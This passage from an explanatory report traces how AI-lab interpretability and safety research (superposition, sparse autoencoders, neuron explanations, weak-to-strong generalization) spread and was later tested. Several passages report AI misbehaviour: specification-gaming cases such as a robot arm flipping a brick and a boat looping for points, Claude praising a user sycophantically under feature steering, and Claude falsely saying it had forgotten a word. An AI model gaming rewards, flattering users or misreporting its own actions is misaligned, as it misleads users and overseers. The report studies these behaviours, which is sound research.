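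Elhage and colleagues also varied the relative importance of two features and found that networks switch abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. But some of the geometry seemed to them "too elegant to be true", and they thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### From a toy model to a theory

Later researchers had to tighten the definition of superposition. Elhage and colleagues counted a representation as superposed if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. Taken literally, that would include a network that simply drops a feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, require that the features' directions overlap and that some decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues adopt this definition and show that it separates superposition from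 polysemantic neurons. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45° to its neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though their directions don't overlap, so a polysemantic neuron is weaker evidence of superposition than it first appeared.

According to Shi and colleagues, mathematical work on superposition began in the same year as the toy models, when Adam Scherlis and colleagues formalized how features share a limited number of dimensions. In 2024, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit showed that, for certain families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute with features in superposition than to store the results. Other theorists have asked how wide a layer must be if only k features are active at once. The width must grow nearly with k squared if a single linear readout has to work for every combination of features, but only roughly in proportion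 to k with more elaborate decoding methods. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on how the next part of the network reads them.

The most prominent academic result to come from the toy model concerns scaling laws, which describe how loss regularly falls as language models get bigger. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used Anthropic's model with minor changes and made some features more common than others. When the networks used little superposition, the loss came mostly from features the networks had dropped, so it depended on how common those features were. When the networks stored nearly everything in superposition, the loss came from overlap between features, and doubling the number of dimensions roughly halved it across a wide range of feature frequencies.

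Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition and the predicted relationship between size and loss. NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2025 and named it a runner-up for best paper. Their results are much better evidence that superposition matters in real models than Anthropic had in 2022. Still, the evidence is a match between a simple theory and measured losses, and the toy model leaves out the transformer layers that do most of a language model's computation.

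Prieto and colleagues, at Imperial College London, revised the theory itself. In the original account, interference is noise, which a network reduces by spreading its features apart and filtering out the noise that remains. That works when features occur independently, but words in real text don't occur independently. The researchers trained the same type of network to reconstruct which words appeared in each passage of a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the 10,000 most frequent words but excluding very common ones such as prepositions.

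When the network had few dimensions, or when training penalized large weights, it placed related words close together. "December" then helped it restore "Christmas", so some of the interference was useful. The months of the year formed a circle. Researchers had already seen this pattern in real language models, but the original theory did not explain it. Prieto and colleagues call the theory incomplete rather than wrong, because their networks still used the ReLU to filter out harmful interference.

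Correlations may also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes ten networks trained from different random starting points, each storing six classes in two dimensions. The average similarity between the networks' arrangements was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs and 0.92 with strongly correlated ones. The paper mainly studies attacks that fool a network with tiny changes to its input. *Toy Models of Superposition* had reported preliminary evidence linking such attacks to superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) extends the work on geometry with mathematical tools for describing how all the features in a network interact, instead of comparing them two at a time.

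Superposition also gave researchers a reason to build sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the overlapping features again.

### Why the ideas were easy to pick up

Anyone with an open-weight model can look for induction heads by feeding it a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy. The average share of attention that a head gives to those tokens is its induction score, between 0 and 1. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the test with a sequence of 1,000 common tokens. In the eight models of *Reading Without a Reader*, a head chosen at random would score about 0.011, while the best heads scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

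Olsson and colleagues made this test possible in 2022 by defining an induction head by two things that anyone can measure on repeated random tokens: whether it attends to the right earlier token, and whether it makes that token more likely as the next prediction. They admitted that the 2021 paper had been a bit vague about the term. Neel Nanda, one of the 2022 paper's main authors, also helped to spread the method. He later worked with Joseph Bloom on TransformerLens, free software for studying language models. Yin and Steinhardt, Şahin and colleagues, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* all compute the score in a way they credit to Nanda and Bloom.

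The toy models of superposition were even more accessible because they need no language model. They use a single weight matrix and artificial data, and Anthropic put code online that reproduces several of the figures. Liu et al. and Prieto et al. kept the basic network and changed the data, so they could show exactly where their results differed from Anthropic's without access to anything the company had kept private.

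Easy tests also helped the weaker claims spread. It is much easier to find heads with high induction scores than to show that a model depends on them for a particular ability. A high score alone shows only that a head can copy. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) addresses this gap by removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number at random.

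Both ideas have since entered teaching materials and surveys of the subject. ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and NeurIPS hosted one in 2025. The online lecture notes *Mechanistic Interpretability and Circuit Analysis* start from the 2021 framework and go on to induction heads. Shi and colleagues organize a long survey around superposition and take their basic setting from *Toy Models of Superposition*. They include unreviewed lab research alongside journal and conference papers, but call Anthropic's paper a "report".

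This influence is harder to quantify. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers that mention both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". They found 23 from 2024, against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Both figures understate the amount of research, but the figure of 23 is especially unreliable. The database does not list the blogs and forums where much of the research on mechanistic interpretability appeared, and many relevant papers never use the word "mechanistic".

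Uptake was also concentrated among people who build or study language models. Calderon and Reichart (2024) used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers on interpreting language software in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. They found that researchers in other fields, such as medicine and the social sciences, rarely used explanations of a model's internal parts. Those researchers mostly wanted to know why a model gave a particular answer, and often chose older tools that came with easy-to-use software.

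## How did sparse dictionary learning become a research field, and what happened to its claims?

Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to separate the overlapping features that *Toy Models of Superposition* had described. In the autumn of 2023, two papers showed that these autoencoders could find understandable features in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of the method.

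Anthropic had first tried to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained why this did not work. Suppose a model has one neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favors a neuron that mixes two features, even without superposition. Anthropic turned instead to extracting features from ordinary models after training.

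### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a particularly simple version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

x is the list of activations at one place in the language model, and each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature. The encoder (first line) measures how far x points in each direction, adds a learned constant b for each feature, and replaces negative results with zero. This gives c, the strength of every feature. The decoder (second line) multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂.

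Training reduces the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

over millions of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The constant α sets the balance between them.

For example, suppose x is (0.2, 2) and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let b be −0.3 for every feature and α be 0.6.

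1. The encoder's raw scores are 0.2, 2 and −1.72.
2. Adding b gives −0.1, 1.7 and −2.02, and the ReLU turns these into 0, 1.7 and 0. Only the second feature is active.
3. The decoder returns 1.7 × (0, 1), which is (0, 1.7).
4. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and the penalty is 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02. The loss is 1.15.

The autoencoder could have reproduced x perfectly with two features, at strengths 0.2 and 2, but the higher penalty would have raised the loss to 1.32. The penalty therefore discourages using features that explain very little. It also leads the autoencoder to understate the second feature, because the loss is lower than the 1.24 it would be if that feature were used alone at its full strength of 2.

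The dictionary in this example has three features for two dimensions, so many combinations of features could produce the same activations. The problem has a useful answer only because few features are active at once. Superposition is supposed to work under the same condition, which is why the method suited the theory well.

After training, researchers read the texts in which a feature is most active and try to work out what it represents. The loss does not reward features for being meaningful to people or useful for any task.

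### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

Cunningham and his four co-authors posted their paper to arXiv on September 15, 2023. They belonged to small organizations outside the big companies, including the nonprofit EleutherAI and the research training program MATS. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its thread on October 4, the same day Cunningham's group posted its third version. Both papers responded to *Toy Models of Superposition* and cited an interim report on sparse autoencoders that Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had posted with two colleagues on a web forum.

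| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | arXiv, then ICLR 2024 | Anthropic's website only |
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both open-weight | A one-layer model trained by Anthropic |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Dictionary size | 0.5 to 8 times the model's dimensions | 512 to 131,072 features, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons |
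| Main comparisons | Random directions and two standard statistical methods | Neurons, and a model with shuffled weights |
| Loss of information | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to 40 in one test | The features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction |

Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from texts that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and the correlation with the true activity was the feature's score. In early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than directions from other methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. They also reported scores for the first five features in a dictionary, instead of the best five. These ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so some descriptions were useless by this measure.

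The researchers also tested whether the features affected the model's behavior. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, a model should predict "Bob". The researchers edited features to make the model respond as if the sentence had named Vanessa instead of Bob. This took fewer edits than with principal component analysis, a standard way of breaking data into directions.

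Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much simpler model in much greater depth. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model wrote text that matched the feature's interpretation. They also found a nearly identical Arabic feature in a second model trained from a different random start. A human rater gave the typical feature a score of 12, which meant it had a confident and specific interpretation, and gave the typical neuron a 0.

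A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Readers could judge for themselves in an interactive browser of features from 90 dictionaries. But Bricken and colleagues admitted that they had spent a long time looking for a single metric for whether an autoencoder was working, and had found nothing satisfactory.

### What the pair shows about a lab's name

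The two papers presented similar ideas 19 days apart, but only one had a famous name behind it. Citations are a poor measure of how much the name mattered, because later researchers usually cite the papers together, as Saphra and Wiegreffe did and as Lamsiyah and colleagues did. The lesser-known paper therefore got credit for the method without a big company behind it.

Small signs suggest that Anthropic's version became the one people learned from. OpenAI's researchers took their baseline design from it in 2024. Setpal (2024), in *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability*, built two talks for a machine learning group at Purdue University around Anthropic's papers of 2021 and 2023. But the feature browser and appendix of training advice in Anthropic's version are enough to explain why people learned from it. There is no good record of press coverage for either paper. Anthropic publicized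 its work on its corporate site, and Cunningham's group did so on LessWrong, in a post titled *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*.

The papers differ too much in other ways to isolate the effect of the name. Anthropic used at least 160 times as much data and had almost five times as many authors. Cunningham's group had the advantage of studying models with several layers. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the group's work gave them more confidence in their own results.

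The two groups also knew each other. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, had commented on drafts of the other paper, as had Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on autoencoders. By the following May, Cunningham was a co-author on an Anthropic paper. The two papers therefore show that well-connected outsiders could win recognition in this field. They cannot show how much more recognition the outsiders' paper would have received with Anthropic's name on it, or how much less if Anthropic had not published on the subject three weeks later.

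### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

Neither paper showed that the method would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to scam emails, deception and errors in code.

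Changing these features produced the most striking results. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally explained that the saying was old. But it called the user "an unmatched genius" when a feature for sycophantic praise was set to five times its maximum. Willison called the research "big advances" in a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

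The overall measurements were less impressive. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained. In the largest one, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of a deception feature, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. In the abstract of the arXiv version, which Anthropic posted two years later, they said they lacked rigorous ways to tell whether the features captured the model's actual computations.

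They also compared their features with directions they computed from the same handful of examples, and found the features easier to interpret and usually better for steering. They said that simpler methods might still be useful in general, but did not test classifiers trained on plenty of labeled data, which later became the central comparison.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. In the numerical example above, TopK with k = 1 would keep the second feature at its full strength of 2 instead of shrinking it to 1.7. With further changes to training, only 7% of the features were dead.

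Gao and colleagues also criticized how researchers had been measuring success. A common test replaces a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compares the damage to the damage done by setting the activations to zero. OpenAI's autoencoder scored 98.2% on this test. But zeroing the activations that run through the whole model does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, and found it was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed.

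OpenAI's "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also warned of an "illusion" of interpretability. One feature from earlier research responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet describing it as a feature for every use of "stop" scored highly. ICLR accepted the paper in 2025 and chose it for a talk.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also took up the subject. The team said Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired its first collection of informal notes, which listed scaling autoencoders and studying their basic science as the team's two main goals. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented a design that separates choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are. Many other variants followed, and several groups released trained autoencoders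 that outsiders could use for free.

### The tests that lowered expectations

By early 2025, researchers had found many ways to improve autoencoders but had little evidence that autoencoders worked better than simpler tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something in a model's activations. They compared probes that used autoencoder features with ordinary probes under difficult conditions. The autoencoder probes did worse on average across datasets in every condition. The autoencoders seemed good at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

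*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported that earlier successful studies had each examined a single example, and that their comparisons varied in rigor. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) wrote that promising results had repeatedly fooled them at first. They "really wanted SAEs to win", but the SAEs' advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

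Google DeepMind released its own results in March 2025, in a post called *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that a tool good enough for ambitious safety work should already be useful for something. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

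The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The team expected autoencoder probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

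Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some relevant information.

The autoencoder helped in one respect. The team learned from one of its features that the harmless training examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have told them apart by looking for question marks. The team removed this clue before making the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe.

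The team was unsure how to interpret the result. They thought the autoencoder might have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts. They said this experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had meanwhile reported poor results with autoencoders in steering models and removing knowledge from them. The team speculated that the field had "over-invested" in autoencoders, and turned to other work. Two of its members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-authored *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

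Later tests cast doubt on whether autoencoders find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. This is not a general success rate. In another artificial test, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. The correct features of real language models are unknown, so nobody knows which result is closer to how autoencoders perform on them.

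Other researchers compared autoencoders for trained models with those for models with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the two received similar interpretability scores in several settings. Anthropic had tried a similar control in 2023. Its researchers looked through the random model's features and found that most of those that made sense just responded to single tokens. The difference was apparently clearer when people read the features than in the automatic scores that much of the field came to use.

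On a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, a direction computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the autoencoder version. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

### What defenders say

Anthropic has continued to use autoencoders, and in June 2026 it called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behavior in its models. Its researchers typically start with a worrying transcript and look at which features are active, such as features for distress or for recognizing a test. They can use those features to monitor other transcripts.

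This is a reasonable reply to the probing results, because a researcher can train a probe only after deciding what to look for. In 2024, for example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. One of the active features represented internal conflict, which they had not thought to look for. When they strengthened it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Smith and colleagues also thought autoencoders were promising for this kind of exploration.

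But exploration depends on interpreting features correctly. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that seemed to represent the color green. Suppressing one changed Claude's answer about the color of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical color codes used on web pages. These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

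The researchers then made ten groups of features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which feature in each group would change a model's answer. This was a hard test because the features in each group had been chosen to look alike. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Such texts are the standard evidence for what a feature means, but with them Claude did little better than guessing. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which tokens and later features each one promoted.

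Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that many of the disagreements come from treating different claims as one. A feature may have a clear meaning without being useful for a task, and it may be useful for steering even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. In one case they discuss, an edit changed a model's answer by activating a pathway that had been dormant before the researchers intervened, so it did not reveal how the model had produced its original answer.

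### Would peer review have caught the weaknesses?

ICLR reviewed and accepted Cunningham and colleagues' paper (listed there under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues), which did not compare autoencoders with trained probes. It also accepted a paper in which Gao and colleagues used probes, but they compared single autoencoder features with single dimensions of the model's activations. That is a much weaker baseline than a probe that can use all the dimensions. In a NeurIPS paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues began their abstract by calling autoencoders "an effective technique" for finding interpretable features, and presented a better trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Kantamneni and Engels later concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is.

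Papers that shared the assumptions of Anthropic's unreviewed work still passed peer review. Reviewers might have caught individual weaknesses, but most of the field judged a new autoencoder by comparing it with older ones. Anthropic's researchers had also disclosed many of the problems, including the lack of a good measure of success.

Reviewers from another research community might have done better. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out in 2024 that autoencoders rely on the assumptions that features are linear and naturally sparse, and are open to many of the criticisms that language researchers had made of probes years earlier. Some of those probes had seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and a reviewer who remembered this could have asked for stronger baselines in 2023. The decisive experiments would still have taken a lot of work. DeepMind's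 required a capable open-weight model, trained autoencoders and almost 9,000 carefully prepared prompts.

Some of the later corrections went through peer review and others did not. ICML accepted *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, while DeepMind's team published its results as informal notes because it did not think they would suit a paper. Seven of the eight people who wrote those notes had also written the NeurIPS paper in which they described autoencoders as effective.

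## Did OpenAI's and DeepMind's technical posts gain standing in the same way?

Academics also read OpenAI and Google DeepMind research that had not passed peer review, but neither lab relied on one continuous series as Anthropic did. The OpenAI posts that outsiders built on most gave them a downloadable model, a way of scoring explanations, or an experiment that works on small models. DeepMind combined conference papers with informal notes on a public forum.

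### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI was publishing this way before Anthropic existed. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI hosted the accompanying technical paper itself and never published it at a conference or in a journal.

OpenAI's main claim was that GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, could do well on tests it had not trained for. In one of these, LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage. The best previous model had a perplexity of 99, roughly equivalent to choosing among 99 equally likely words. GPT-2's perplexity was 8.6, and OpenAI estimated that people's was roughly 1 to 2. GPT-2 was still far behind specialized systems in summarization and translation.

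OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to mass-produce spam or misleading news. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, called the decision an experiment, and said it might be wrong. From May it released larger versions in stages and shared the full model with selected partners. It published the full weights in November, and acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that other groups had released larger models since August.

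The announcement influenced other groups within months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called GROVER, used it to study how to detect machine-written text, and also withheld the largest versions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discussed the ethics and decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. OpenAI also testified in Congress about synthetic media. OpenAI chose what to include in the follow-up, so it may underrepresent critics. OpenAI also judged its own experiment a success, concluding that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review.

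Over time, researchers mostly used GPT-2's weights. The model is small enough for a university group to run, and it became a common test subject in interpretability research. Researchers could use it this way without accepting any of the claims in OpenAI's paper.

### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

Four years later, OpenAI published something much closer to a Transformer Circuits paper. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) is a web page with a detailed account of who did what, and its suggested citation has a web address in place of a conference name. Cammarata and his coauthor Gabriel Goh had both worked on the Circuits thread at Distill. The OpenAI team also thanked Olah and Anthropic's interpretability team for discussions and feedback, so some of the same people were informally reviewing work at both companies.

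Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Cunningham and colleagues later did the same for autoencoder features. Just over 1,000 of the GPT-2 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority" scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. People also wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. OpenAI released the explanations, scores and code, and hoped that other researchers would improve on them.

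The scoring method, published on a web page without peer review, was more influential than the explanations. Cunningham and colleagues adopted it as a measuring tool four months later, in a paper that passed peer review at ICLR.

OpenAI had warned that the tool's explanations described only correlations, so even one with a high score could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Leo Gao, a co-author, had also noticed that explanations were often too broad. In several later tests, automatic scores did little to separate trained models from random ones.

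The paper was also taught at university. In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (December 2024) credited it to OpenAI's "departed but not forgotten" interpretability team. By December 2025 OpenAI had an interpretability team again, but its work in the area had been less continuous than Anthropic's. The paper remained useful because other people could run its method without the original team.

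### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. They studied an analogy in which a weak model supervises a strong one. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a strong model, the "student", on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers to find its "ceiling". Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

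PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model's ceiling is 90%. A student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. If it had only learned to imitate the weak model, it would score about 60%, for a PGR of about 0.

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at roughly GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to encourage confident predictions, and GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap. The results were much worse for reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people will prefer. This was a serious limitation because companies use reward models to train their chatbots. None of the methods worked consistently in every setting.

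The researchers also described weaknesses in the analogy. GPT-4's training data already contained human-level work, so its abilities may have been unusually easy to draw out. A future system may be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

OpenAI's paper was on its website and arXiv for months before ICML accepted it. Outsiders could run similar experiments with any pair of weak and strong models, and OpenAI provided code. The topic also suited theorists, because Burns and colleagues had described it as a special case of weak supervision, an established field that studies how models learn from unreliable labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which built on that connection, appeared in May 2024, two months before the ICML conference, so at least some academics had started work on the idea before OpenAI presented it there.

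*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later put theoretical limits on the idea by bounding how accurate a student can be. The weak teacher must itself generalize well, and its confidence should match how often it is right. The student should also stop training before it learns too many of the teacher's mistakes. When the task is to predict a quantity, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. A student that copies its teacher perfectly therefore has no guaranteed advantage. The requirement for a good teacher matters because OpenAI hoped to use supervisors far weaker than their students.

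### DeepMind's reference post and research notes

DeepMind's best-known safety post, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), contained no new experiment. It discussed AI systems that satisfy the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it when the bottom of the red brick was high enough. The arm turned the red brick upside down instead. In a boat-racing game, a system kept circling to hit the same green blocks for points instead of finishing the race.

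Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such examples, many from other people's lists. They set out three problems for future research: expressing the intended task in the reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the system's surroundings, and preventing the system from tampering with the reward.

*Specification gaming* never went through peer review, although the team thanked two researchers for feedback. The team meant it to introduce the problem to researchers in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. It drew little response at first, and one author asked safety researchers for comments. Under the LessWrong copy, several praised the writing but found most of the content obvious. One thought it would be ideal for undergraduates new to the subject. Another was puzzled that it seemed to have no call to action for reinforcement learning researchers.

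One forum reader asked why the arm had not put the upside-down brick on top of the other, which would have raised its bottom even higher. An author explained that the arm received a fixed reward once the bottom was more than 3 centimeters up, and promised to correct the description. Colleagues had missed the ambiguity, and DeepMind's own page still has the old wording.

Researchers commonly cite the post for its definition and examples. Its authors claimed no novelty, and conference reviewers might well have rejected it for lacking any. It gained standing as a convenient reference rather than by changing a field's theory or methods.

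DeepMind's interpretability team made more direct use of Anthropic's approach. Its first progress update, in April 2024, contained small studies, replications and negative results that did not meet the team's "bar for a paper". In one study, the team tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. The team used a sparse autoencoder to split an existing vector that made GPT-2 XL write angrily into features. One feature worked better than the original vector on at least one measure and no worse on the others. A vector that made the model write about weddings gave more mixed results.

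The team posted these updates on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where readers vote on posts. In the forum's list of *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the full version of the first update has a score of 80, and the second, which reported the negative autoencoder results, has 117. These scores measure interest among forum users, who are a small and unusual part of the research community.

The notes were also easy to overlook in counts of research. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, shared a study of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Arthur Conmy, a member of DeepMind's interpretability team, objected that it missed about half of the team's output from those years. The study counted Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* but left out two DeepMind posts that Conmy considered comparable,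 the first progress update and a study of how models recall facts.

One of the study's authors, commenting as Oscar, explained that they had included *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic's website linked to it as a "paper", and they preferred to let each company decide what counted as one. In this count, Anthropic therefore gained credit through a label on its own website, while DeepMind lost credit because it used the word more strictly.

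### Three ways of publishing

| Work | First form | Later review | Main outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 report (2019) | Announcement and paper on OpenAI's site | None | The model itself, as a test subject |
| *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) | Announcement and web paper from OpenAI | None | Scoring explanations of neurons and features |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) | OpenAI's site and arXiv | ICML 2024 | Theory of how strong models learn from weak ones |
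| OpenAI's alignment blog (from 2025) | Short technical posts and essays | None for the posts themselves | Too early to tell |
| *Specification gaming* (2020) | Post on DeepMind's site | None | Definition and examples |
| DeepMind's safety blog | Mostly short accounts of new papers | Varies by paper | Helping researchers decide what to read |
| DeepMind's interpretability updates (from 2024) | Notes on the Alignment Forum | None for the notes themselves | Evidence in the debate over sparse autoencoders |

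Anthropic's thread gives specialists one place to look, and its papers often build on one another. OpenAI usually announces a large result to the general public and attaches a paper for specialists, as it did with *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), about models it had trained to be easier to trace. This approach can reach many people, but it leaves no obvious place for small or unfinished results.

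OpenAI started its Alignment Research Blog in December 2025, describing it in *Hello World* as a "lab notebook" for work that it would not otherwise have published. In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, one OpenAI researcher wrote that the company had been doing more safety research than the researcher expected on joining that January, but much of it was too short or informal for the main blog. OpenAI's famous posts are therefore a poor sample of its safety research, since outsiders never saw many of the smaller results.

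In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, one of the first technical posts on the *Alignment Research Blog*, Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the features behind a model's misaligned answers, building on autoencoder research by Cunningham's group, Anthropic and OpenAI itself. In late 2026, the blog's front page featured a method for finding useful safety-test data and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blog does not yet have a post as widely used as the neuron paper.

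One commenter on the LessWrong announcement suggested that DeepMind copy the idea. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team already posted informal work on the forum, and that a separate website would mainly attach the company's brand to it. The branding could help the company's reputation and bring in more readers, but the researcher called it a "symmetric weapon", meaning that it helps weak research as much as strong research. The commenter agreed and withdrew the suggestion.

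This criticism is fair when a company uses its name to promote preliminary results. But DeepMind's safety team mostly uses its Medium blog to present papers as they come out. According to the same researcher, the blog is for people in the safety community who don't have time to read a full paper. For a paper on a training method called MONA, the team wrote a Medium post for machine learning researchers and a LessWrong post for safety specialists.

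### What the labs hold back

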